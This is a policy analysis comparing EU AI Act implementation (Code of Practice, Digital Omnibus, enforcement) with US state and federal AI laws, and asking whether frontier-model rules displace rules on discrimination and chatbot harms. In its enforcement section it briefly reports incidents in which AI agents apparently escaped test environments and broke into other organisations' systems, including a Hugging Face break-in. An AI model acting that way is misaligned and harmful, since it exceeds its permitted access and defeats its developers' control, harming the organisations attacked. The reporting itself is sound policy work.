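The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

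The Commission appointed independent experts to turn this definition into a list of risks for the Code. Close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on the drafts. CDT (2024) complained that the first draft dealt with bias and discrimination last and quite narrowly. The third draft, in March 2025, went further. As Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, report, it made assessment compulsory for only four risks:

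- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination moved to an optional list, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material, threats to democratic processes and many other risks. Developers didn't have to define what level of these risks they would consider unacceptable. Under the draft, developers were to select an optional risk for further assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. Outside assessors were required to check only the risks that the developer had identified, so a developer that overlooked discrimination could pass the assessment without anyone testing for it.

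The drafters gave two reasons. They read the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" as excluding harms that weaker models are just as able to cause. They also thought the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The experts who led this part of the drafting later said they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies.

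CDT responds to the second reason by examining each of the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many developers don't run one. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require them to assess effects on rights. Regulators still have to decide case by case whether data protection law applies to a model. The AI Act's own rules on discrimination apply mainly to systems.

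On the first reason, CDT points out that one of the Act's recitals lists harmful bias and discrimination among systemic risks. It also cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern holds for current models, some discrimination grows with capability, and the drafters should have counted it as a systemic risk under their own reading.

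5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that the draft could no longer serve as a model for later technical standards, because it mentioned fundamental rights only for informational purposes.

Legislators who had negotiated the Act also objected in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states' governments. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models come under the duties for systemic risk with the question of which risks developers must assess. A model's capabilities help to determine whether the duties apply, but once they do, its developer has to assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental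 rights.

The negotiators know what they meant, but the drafters' reading fits the Act's definition of the risk better. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are part of that definition as well as the test for which models to cover. The negotiators' reading does fit the recital and the Act's stated purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but don't treat them as binding, so it is hard to predict which reading they would adopt.

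In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face criticised the compulsory list from the perspective of open-model developers. It welcomed regular updates to the Code because companies could then concentrate on more immediate risks instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. The July 2026 break-in counts against this argument, since Hugging Face was the victim.

The final Code, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a partial compromise. Every signatory must assess the same four risks. It must also consider other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and identify which of them are systemic for its model. Developers that sign must therefore now look for discrimination, but if a developer concludes that its model's biases aren't specific to frontier capabilities, it has no further duty under the Code to measure or reduce them.

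### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and two other laws. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

The Omnibus delayed the duties for AI in recruitment, credit and the other sensitive fields from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It didn't change the date for the duties on models, which had applied since August 2025. The transparency duties also began on schedule in August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes, though existing systems got four extra months to mark synthetic content.

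The Omnibus also addressed some present harms by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers purpose-built "nudification" apps, as well as general image generators that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Businesses and professionals also break the rule if they use any AI system to make such material, but the Act doesn't cover purely personal use.

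Another change allows developers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Developers now have a clearer legal basis for checking whether their models treat ethnic groups differently, but the Omnibus states that the permission creates no duty to check.

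The largest institutional change is that the AI Office now has exclusive power over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and AI in regulated products, but not recruitment. If OpenAI sold its own applicant-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, while national authorities would supervise the employers who used it. National authorities would still supervise a similar tool from an independent vendor.

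For these systems the Office can inspect business premises, copy records and order a company to give access to its AI. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

### Whether frontier rules caused the delay

In the Omnibus, the Parliament and the member states blame the delay on the slow creation of national authorities and on late technical standards, which would explain how vendors can meet the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also cites problems with standards as one cause of the delay.

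Frontier rules probably contributed little to either problem. European standards organisations write the standards, and each member state sets up its own authorities. The duties for models needed neither, because they had the Code and a single regulator in Brussels. It is much easier to prepare rules for perhaps 15 companies than for every firm that makes AI for hiring, schools or medical devices. When one law contains both kinds of rules, the frontier rules may therefore tend to be put into practice first, even if nobody prefers them.

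The Code could still plausibly have crowded out work on current AI systems in one way, by occupying officials who might otherwise have written guidance for vendors. The Omnibus also mentions delays to common specifications and other guidance, which could have filled in for the missing standards. The Commission was largely responsible for writing them, and its AI Office had spent much of 2024 and 2025 on the Code. Staffing records could show whether the Code drew officials away from this work, but the Commission doesn't seem to have published any that do.

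Industry pressure is a competing explanation for the delay. Joana Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports an analysis by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. A campaigner also described a consultation with 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. These figures show that companies had much better access than their critics, but not that their arguments changed the result. The two explanations are hard to separate because missing standards gave companies a credible argument for a delay they would have wanted anyway.

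Companies also had reason to resist the duties for models, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw corporate pressure behind the Code's optional list. But the duties for models had already begun when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and suspending a rule in force is more conspicuous than postponing one that hasn't started. Mondaq (2026) reports that legislators missed an expected agreement on the Omnibus in late April because they disagreed about AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which doesn't suggest that frontier models were the obstacle.

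The new bans are further evidence against a general loss of interest in present harms. Legislators added them to the same law that postponed the high-risk duties, and the bans took effect about four months later. A ban on making certain images is much simpler to implement than a duty to test hiring tools for bias, because companies can begin to comply with the ban without a technical standard.

On this evidence, missing standards and industry pressure explain the delay better than frontier rules do. But the delay weakens the argument that frontier rules can be narrow because the rules for systems cover other harms. The drafters of the Code left discrimination largely to the Act's rules for systems, and legislators postponed those rules a year after the final Code appeared. Until December 2027, neither the vendor of a hiring tool nor the developer of its model has a firm duty under the AI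 Act to test it for bias. Equality and data protection law still apply, but a rejected applicant usually has to suspect discrimination before these laws are much help.

### Hiring tools that may never have to comply

The high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless a system's design changes significantly afterwards. The Act had this exemption from the start, but the Omnibus gave vendors longer to qualify for it. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act as a parliamentary adviser, told Joana Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said the timetable encouraged companies to bring their riskiest systems to market early.

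Most of this warning holds under the final text. A vendor that has lawfully sold a single copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030, so a private employer could buy an exempt tool in 2032. General-purpose models released before August 2025 are treated less generously, because their developers must make them comply by August 2027.

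The exemption may matter less for tools built on frontier models. A vendor that replaces the underlying model every year will find it hard to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly, although the Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. A simple scoring program left unchanged for a decade could stay exempt that whole time. Such programs can also discriminate, and the frontier rules will never cover them.

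### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100.

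The Omnibus provides for the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget. The Office now also has to supervise many everyday systems, so one set of duties could still crowd out the other within the Office. For example, inspectors investigating an escaped agent would have less time to investigate a chatbot that harms teenagers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

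In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies. The Act has exemptions for research, and some lawyers think its duties cover only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

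The official's reading would let the Commission respond to an escape but give it little basis for demanding precautions beforehand. The Code is more helpful here because its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks during development, even before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

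Enforcement of the new bans began on 2 December. Companies that violate them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage for breaking the frontier rules. On the first day, the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The guidelines for applying the bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

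## American states: separate laws for frontier models, chatbots and automated decisions

The EU put its duties for frontier models and for hiring tools in one law. American states mostly write a separate statute for each problem, so a legislature can pass, amend or repeal one without reopening the rest. This makes the states a good place to check whether frontier laws crowd out laws on current systems by using up a legislature's limited time. If they do, the states that pass frontier laws should pass fewer or weaker laws on current systems.

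### California's statutes side by side

California had taken 38 major actions on AI by the end of 2025, more than twice as many as any other state, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A company that trains a frontier model and runs its own chatbot there has to comply with several statutes. The table combines the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) with summaries from MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) and Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

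| Subject | Statute | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for the largest | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports |
| Training data | Disclosure law, with duties since January 2026 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | Describe the training data on a public website |
| Content labels | AI Transparency Act, extended in 2025 and 2026 | Makers of image, video and audio generators; from 2027, sites that host such systems | Offer labels for synthetic content; don't knowingly host systems that lack the required hidden labels |
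| Companion chatbots | SB 243 (2025) and SB 1119 (2026) | Whoever offers the chatbot to Californians | Crisis protocol, risk assessment, protective settings for children |
| Workplace decisions | SB 947 (2026) | Employers | Don't discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the output of an automated system |

SB 53 leaves the other laws in the table unchanged. It overrides only city and county rules adopted since January 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

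The chatbot rules have become much stricter than the frontier rules. SB 243 required operators to have a protocol for users who mention suicide and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. It also requires annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) notes. SB 1119, signed in September 2026 and known as Adam's Law, replaced SB 243's provisions on minors with a longer list. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The operator must also find out users' ages or treat everyone as a child.

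For the fifteen-year-old in the earlier example, the default settings would end a session after an hour, limit her to two hours a day, and turn off the chatbot's lasting memory of their conversations. Only a parent could change them. Operators must undergo independent audits of child safety, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue. SB 53 does not require audits, and only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of its safety and reporting duties.

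Job applicants gained less, because SB 947's limits on discipline and dismissal protect people who already have a job. Applicants still have to rely mainly on ordinary employment discrimination law. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the business group CalChamber led the opposition, arguing that vague definitions would create compliance problems for employers. Newsom signed it on the last possible day.

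### Whether SB 813 shields companies from lawsuits

In September 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on AI audits. Early drafts of SB 813 contained the liability shield that the AI Now Institute had warned about, although private bodies approved by the attorney general, rather than the developers themselves, would have certified the models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI. Under a weaker draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

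Legislators removed both shields before the bill passed. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit's compliance with the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Compliance with SB 813 therefore doesn't protect a company from other claims. If a family sued a chatbot company over a teenager's death, the company could tell the jury about its audit. This might help a little, because a state-approved auditor may impress jurors, but the company could still lose.

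SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but it doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. These organizations can charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register, meet standards of independence and keep their records for at least ten years.

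These two laws could serve both sets of rules, so the same auditor might check a frontier developer's safety framework and a children's chatbot under the same standards of independence. Whether either audit happens depends on other statutes. So far, California has required audits of children's chatbots but not of frontier developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 follow SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds for compute, revenue and catastrophic harm. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

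| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Time to report a critical incident, if nobody is in imminent danger | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
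| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. A developer could therefore pass even if its framework accepted too much risk.

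Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering SB 315, so the agency that runs it won't need money that the state would otherwise spend on other work. Frontier cases could still take up time that the attorney general's lawyers would otherwise have spent on discrimination or fraud.

Both states have also acted on current systems. New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires a protocol for users who talk about self-harm. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law, which takes effect on 1 January, the same day as the RAISE Act. It bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A chatbot may not tell a child that it has emotions, flatter the child or encourage the child to keep secrets. The attorney general can seek damages, the shutdown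 of the chatbot and the destruction of data. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the industry group Tech:NYC complained of "vague language".

A 2025 Illinois statute bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients on its own. Illinois also gives job applicants firmer protection than most states do. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026 according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and requires them to give notice that they use AI for hiring decisions.

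State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers will probably find it easier to follow one set of procedures everywhere than a separate set for each state. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts use the same basic model, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

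### Connecticut's combined act

Connecticut's SB 5, from 2026, covers several AI subjects. Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that the state adopted only one part of the California and New York approach to frontier models. The law protects whistleblowers who work for frontier developers, but doesn't require those developers to assess risks, report incidents or undergo audits.

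Connecticut went further on some everyday uses, limiting dynamic pricing, in which software adjusts what customers pay. It also has a framework for recognising AI auditors. Combining subjects in one act may help a modest frontier provision pass, but SB 5 isn't evidence that each subject then gets full treatment.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 statute, SB 24-205, was the broadest state law on present harms from AI. It required the makers of high-risk systems in employment, lending, housing and other fields, and the businesses that used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he warned that its "complex compliance regime" needed amending, and he soon set up a working group to revise it.

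In 2025 the bill's original sponsor proposed much lighter duties for deployers, but negotiations failed. Legislators instead postponed the law until 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to consider complaints about its scope (Loeb & Loeb, *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*, 2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI then asked a federal court to block the law, and the Justice Department challenged it too. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement and filed a joint motion with xAI, which the court accepted. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the court's order also covered any replacement law from the same legislative session. Legislators passed the replacement, SB 26-189, by an overwhelming majority, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, before the 2024 law had taken effect. This may not have ended the lawsuit, because xAI had signalled that it would seek an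 injunction against the replacement.

SB 26-189 helps the applicant mainly after she has been rejected. The 2024 law would have required the employer to assess its screening tool for discrimination whether or not anyone complained. The new law drops that assessment and the duty of care, but keeps notice, correction of personal data and human review. The applicant has a right to have a wrong employment date corrected, but not the tool's score. She also can't sue under the act, which only the attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can still be fixed.

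One fairly strong provision prevents vendors and employers from using contracts to shift the cost of their own discrimination to the other party. This limits the practice, described earlier, of AI suppliers making customers "solely responsible" for mistakes.

Colorado has no frontier law, so no such law can have replaced its duty of care. The state's narrower laws fared better than that duty. A DU-CAID report on Colorado's AI legislation lists three signed laws on deepfakes and other synthetic media, and calls the subject the state's most consistent legislative success.

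### Counting state laws by subject

MultiState counts 144 state AI laws in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 put duties only on public bodies, and 27, such as those that set up study groups, contained no duties. Only 28 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers, and two of those were laws on frontier models.

Brennen, at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, used a different method and counted 159 laws for 2025. His 2026 figures stop on 1 July, before Illinois and California signed the laws described above. The table combines the two sources, so small differences between years mean little.

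| Subject | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 144 (MultiState) or 159 (Brennen) | 109 |
| Deepfakes | 67 | No separate figure |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| AI in health insurance decisions | 3, to November | At least 6 |
| Frontier developers | 2 | 1, signed on 6 July, plus Connecticut's whistleblower rule |
| Broad duties against algorithmic discrimination | 0 | None reported; Colorado replaced its 2024 law |

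These figures don't support the claim that frontier laws replaced other laws. Frontier laws made up about 1% of the total in 2025, and chatbot laws increased sevenfold the following year. The total fell from 121 laws by July 2025 to 109 by July 2026, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. But one frontier bill in Illinois can hardly explain why other states enacted fewer laws. Brennen thinks federal pressure on the states may have contributed to the decline.

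The three states with frontier laws are also among the most active on AI overall. California and New York each passed a stricter chatbot law the year after passing a frontier law. But big states may pass more laws on every subject, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that frontier laws don't displace other AI laws. California might have given job applicants more protection if SB 53 hadn't taken up some legislators' time.

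About a dozen bills in 2025 would have placed broad duties on deployers, but none of those aimed at algorithmic discrimination became law. Virginia's came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Like Colorado, Virginia had no frontier law. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, while states were adding narrower consumer protections.

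Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* gives a more hopeful account of employment law. The firm sees states moving from simple notices to audits, reporting and duties to prevent discrimination. Both accounts can be right, because Brennen describes laws that cover many fields at once, while the firm describes only employment. The broader bills seem to have struggled more because of their breadth than because of their subject.

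### Why broad duties fared worse

The number of businesses affected explains much of the difference. SB 53 applies to perhaps five to eight companies, while Colorado's 2024 law would have applied to any business in the state that used AI to screen applicants or borrowers. If a frontier law cost eight developers $3 million each a year and a discrimination law cost 10,000 employers $10,000 each, the annual totals would be $24 million and $100 million. The discrimination law would also have opponents in every legislator's district.

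According to the findings in SB 53, the major frontier developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law required them, though not all of them reported consistently. OpenAI opposed earlier frontier bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup lobbying group Engine. A bill that affects only a few companies can still fail, as California's stricter SB 1047 did when Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

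Chatbot laws have probably spread because the victims are visible. Parents can tell a legislative committee what a chatbot wrote to their child, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her. Republicans controlled the legislature and governorship in eight of the states that passed chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, and Democrats controlled both in six. Only three states, all led by Democrats, passed frontier laws, and they did so without a catastrophe to cite. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws may also have encouraged this pattern, since it listed child safety among the subjects states could still regulate.

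Lobbying influenced state AI laws, though it didn't always succeed. Business groups opposed California's SB 947 and New York's chatbot law, but both governors signed them. The California bill had organised union support and forbids a fairly specific practice. In Colorado, the governor shared businesses' concerns about complexity, which made their complaints much harder to resist.

The cost of compliance also depends on the type of duty. As in the EU, a ban on sexual deepfakes is fairly simple to obey. An employer with a duty to prevent discrimination has to test its tools, keep records and decide how much difference between groups is acceptable. Texas's 2025 law bans AI discrimination only when it is intentional, so a difference in outcomes is not enough to prove a violation. This keeps compliance cheap, but the law is of little use to an applicant whose employer discriminates unintentionally.

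Newsom's 2026 vetoes suggest that cost and unclear drafting also hurt bills on other present harms. He vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy partly because its definitions were imprecise, and a ban on selling sensitive personal data partly because the state budget didn't provide for its cost.

Illinois and California made more progress on employment by amending laws that employers already had to follow. Illinois put its rule on discriminatory AI into its Human Rights Act, and California put SB 947 into its Labor Code. Neither state needed to create a new system for regulating AI in every field, but the amendments don't cover borrowers or tenants, who have to wait for a separate law.

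## Whether a federal frontier law would displace other AI rules

Congress could undo much of this state law through preemption, either by overriding state laws that conflict with a federal statute or by barring states from regulating a subject altogether. Members who want duties for frontier developers need votes, and colleagues who want to end state AI laws may offer theirs in return for preemption. If the preemption applies to more subjects than the new duties do, a job applicant could lose her state's protection without gaining any from the federal rules.

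*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a bargain of this kind. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had motivated her. Concern about catastrophic risk therefore helped preemption gain a Democratic sponsor. This is a more concrete route to crowding out than any in the studies of headlines and searches, but it harms people only if the bargain removes rules that protect them.

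### Attempts at preemption without frontier duties

The earlier attempts to displace state AI laws did not impose duties on frontier developers in return. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an effort to stop states enforcing their AI laws for ten years. According to Bullock, the moratorium would have displaced all state AI laws except generally applicable ones, such as an ordinary ban on discrimination, and put essentially nothing in their place. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from a budget bill.

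President Trump then tried executive action, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But a president can't repeal a state law by order, as Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court ruled on the Justice Department's challenge.

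In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Preemption is implied when a court finds that a state law conflicts with federal law, even though Congress did not explicitly displace state law. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, and by late November no court had settled the matter.

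The White House had meanwhile asked Congress for a statute. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) summarises its framework of 20 March 2026. Congress would preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but states could still enforce general laws to protect children and consumers, and could set rules for their own use of AI. The framework opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI broadly. Congress could therefore preempt a state law on automated decisions without enacting a federal equivalent.

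Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had offered the amendment that removed the 2025 moratorium, proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. After two failed attempts to attach preemption to unrelated legislation, Republican House leaders considered adding it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

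Federal pressure can also stop a state bill without preemption. In Utah, HB 286 would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably use, a child protection plan. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The article reports that the bill then died in the Senate, so neither requirement took effect.

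Frontier rules are therefore not why other AI laws are at risk. Supporters of preemption wanted it before anyone offered them a frontier bill, and they have also been willing to accept child protection rules in exchange for it. If Congress gave up on frontier rules, they would probably look for another bill to pair with preemption.

### Three versions of the federal bargain

Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. On 23 July they introduced its frontier provisions, much revised, as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a further revision, but not the full text.

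The federal proposals differ mainly in what they would stop states from doing. The last row of the table lists savings clauses, which name the state laws a federal statute leaves in force.

| Clause | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Trahan's revision (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states lose | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits, incident reports | Laws weaker than the federal one |
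| Stronger state laws on the same subject | Displaced | Displaced | Stay in force |
| How long | Three years | No limit | Not known until the text appears |
| State laws kept by savings clauses | General laws; rules on activities at or after deployment; common-law claims such as product liability | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protection of minors; the state's own purchase and use of AI | Not known until the text appears |

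The June draft would have displaced more than states' frontier AI laws. It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Some commentators thought the draft would displace only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly, partly because no existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating".

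Rep. Lori Trahan's own office expected a wider effect. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would also have preempted two California laws that are not frontier rules: all of AB 2013, on disclosing training data, and part of SB 942, on labelling synthetic content. An artist who wanted to know whether a company had trained a model on her work would have lost a legal right to information, and voluntary federal standards would have replaced the labelling duty.

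The July bill largely corrects this. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from requiring disclosures about a model's training only if those disclosures relate to catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 should survive. Rules on labeling synthetic content and laws that protect whistleblowers at frontier developers, such as Connecticut's, should also survive because they don't fall within any of the three areas.

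The word "new" in section 9(b) is ambiguous and could spare duties that states had already adopted, such as those in SB 53. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" covered laws, and the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of the laws the clause targets. A court would probably conclude that Congress meant to displace those statutes.

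Trahan's November revision uses floor preemption, under which federal law displaces only weaker state laws. The purpose given in her summary is "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### The three harms under each text

The table shows how the three texts apply to the applicant, the teenager and the hospital. The November results assume that the revision keeps the July bill's subject areas and savings clauses.

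| Harm and state laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair ranking: Colorado's rights of notice and review; Illinois's ban on discriminatory hiring AI | Survive as rules on use | Survive | Survive |
| Teenager's self-harm: chatbot laws in California and New York | Mostly survive; duties before release are open to challenge | Survive | Survive |
| Hospital attack: frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Frozen for three years | Main duties displaced | Survive where they are more protective |

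The applicant keeps her protection under all three texts because Colorado and Illinois regulate what employers do with a tool. The June draft would have been more of a problem for a state that wanted to go further and require vendors to test their models for bias before selling them, because a vendor could have argued that the state was regulating development. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't affect such a law, since bias in hiring isn't a catastrophic risk under its definition.

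The chatbot laws were fairly safe from displacement even under the June draft. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper expected laws on companion chatbots to remain unaffected because the draft didn't apply after deployment. But California's Adam's Law also makes operators assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot, and a company that trained its own model might have argued that this assessment was part of development. The FRONTIER Act removes most of the doubt by saving state laws that specifically protect minors. Unlike the clause on deployers and users, this one doesn't require state laws to avoid regulating model development.

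An adult who talks to a chatbot about suicide has less certain protection. Section 9 defines the reporting area as "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit all of them to catastrophic risk. If a state required a company to report that its crisis filter had failed an adult user, the company might argue that only Congress could impose that duty. The state would answer that it was regulating a deployed product and that the provision's heading mentions only frontier AI. The state has the better argument, but a clearer definition would avoid a lawsuit.

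In the hospital case, the FRONTIER Act would replace state frontier laws with a federal law that is stronger in some ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk, unlike California's, includes help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" if that help isn't publicly available, so it might cover the attacker's intrusion code if the attack injured enough people. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and a company that disobeyed could pay $10 million a day.

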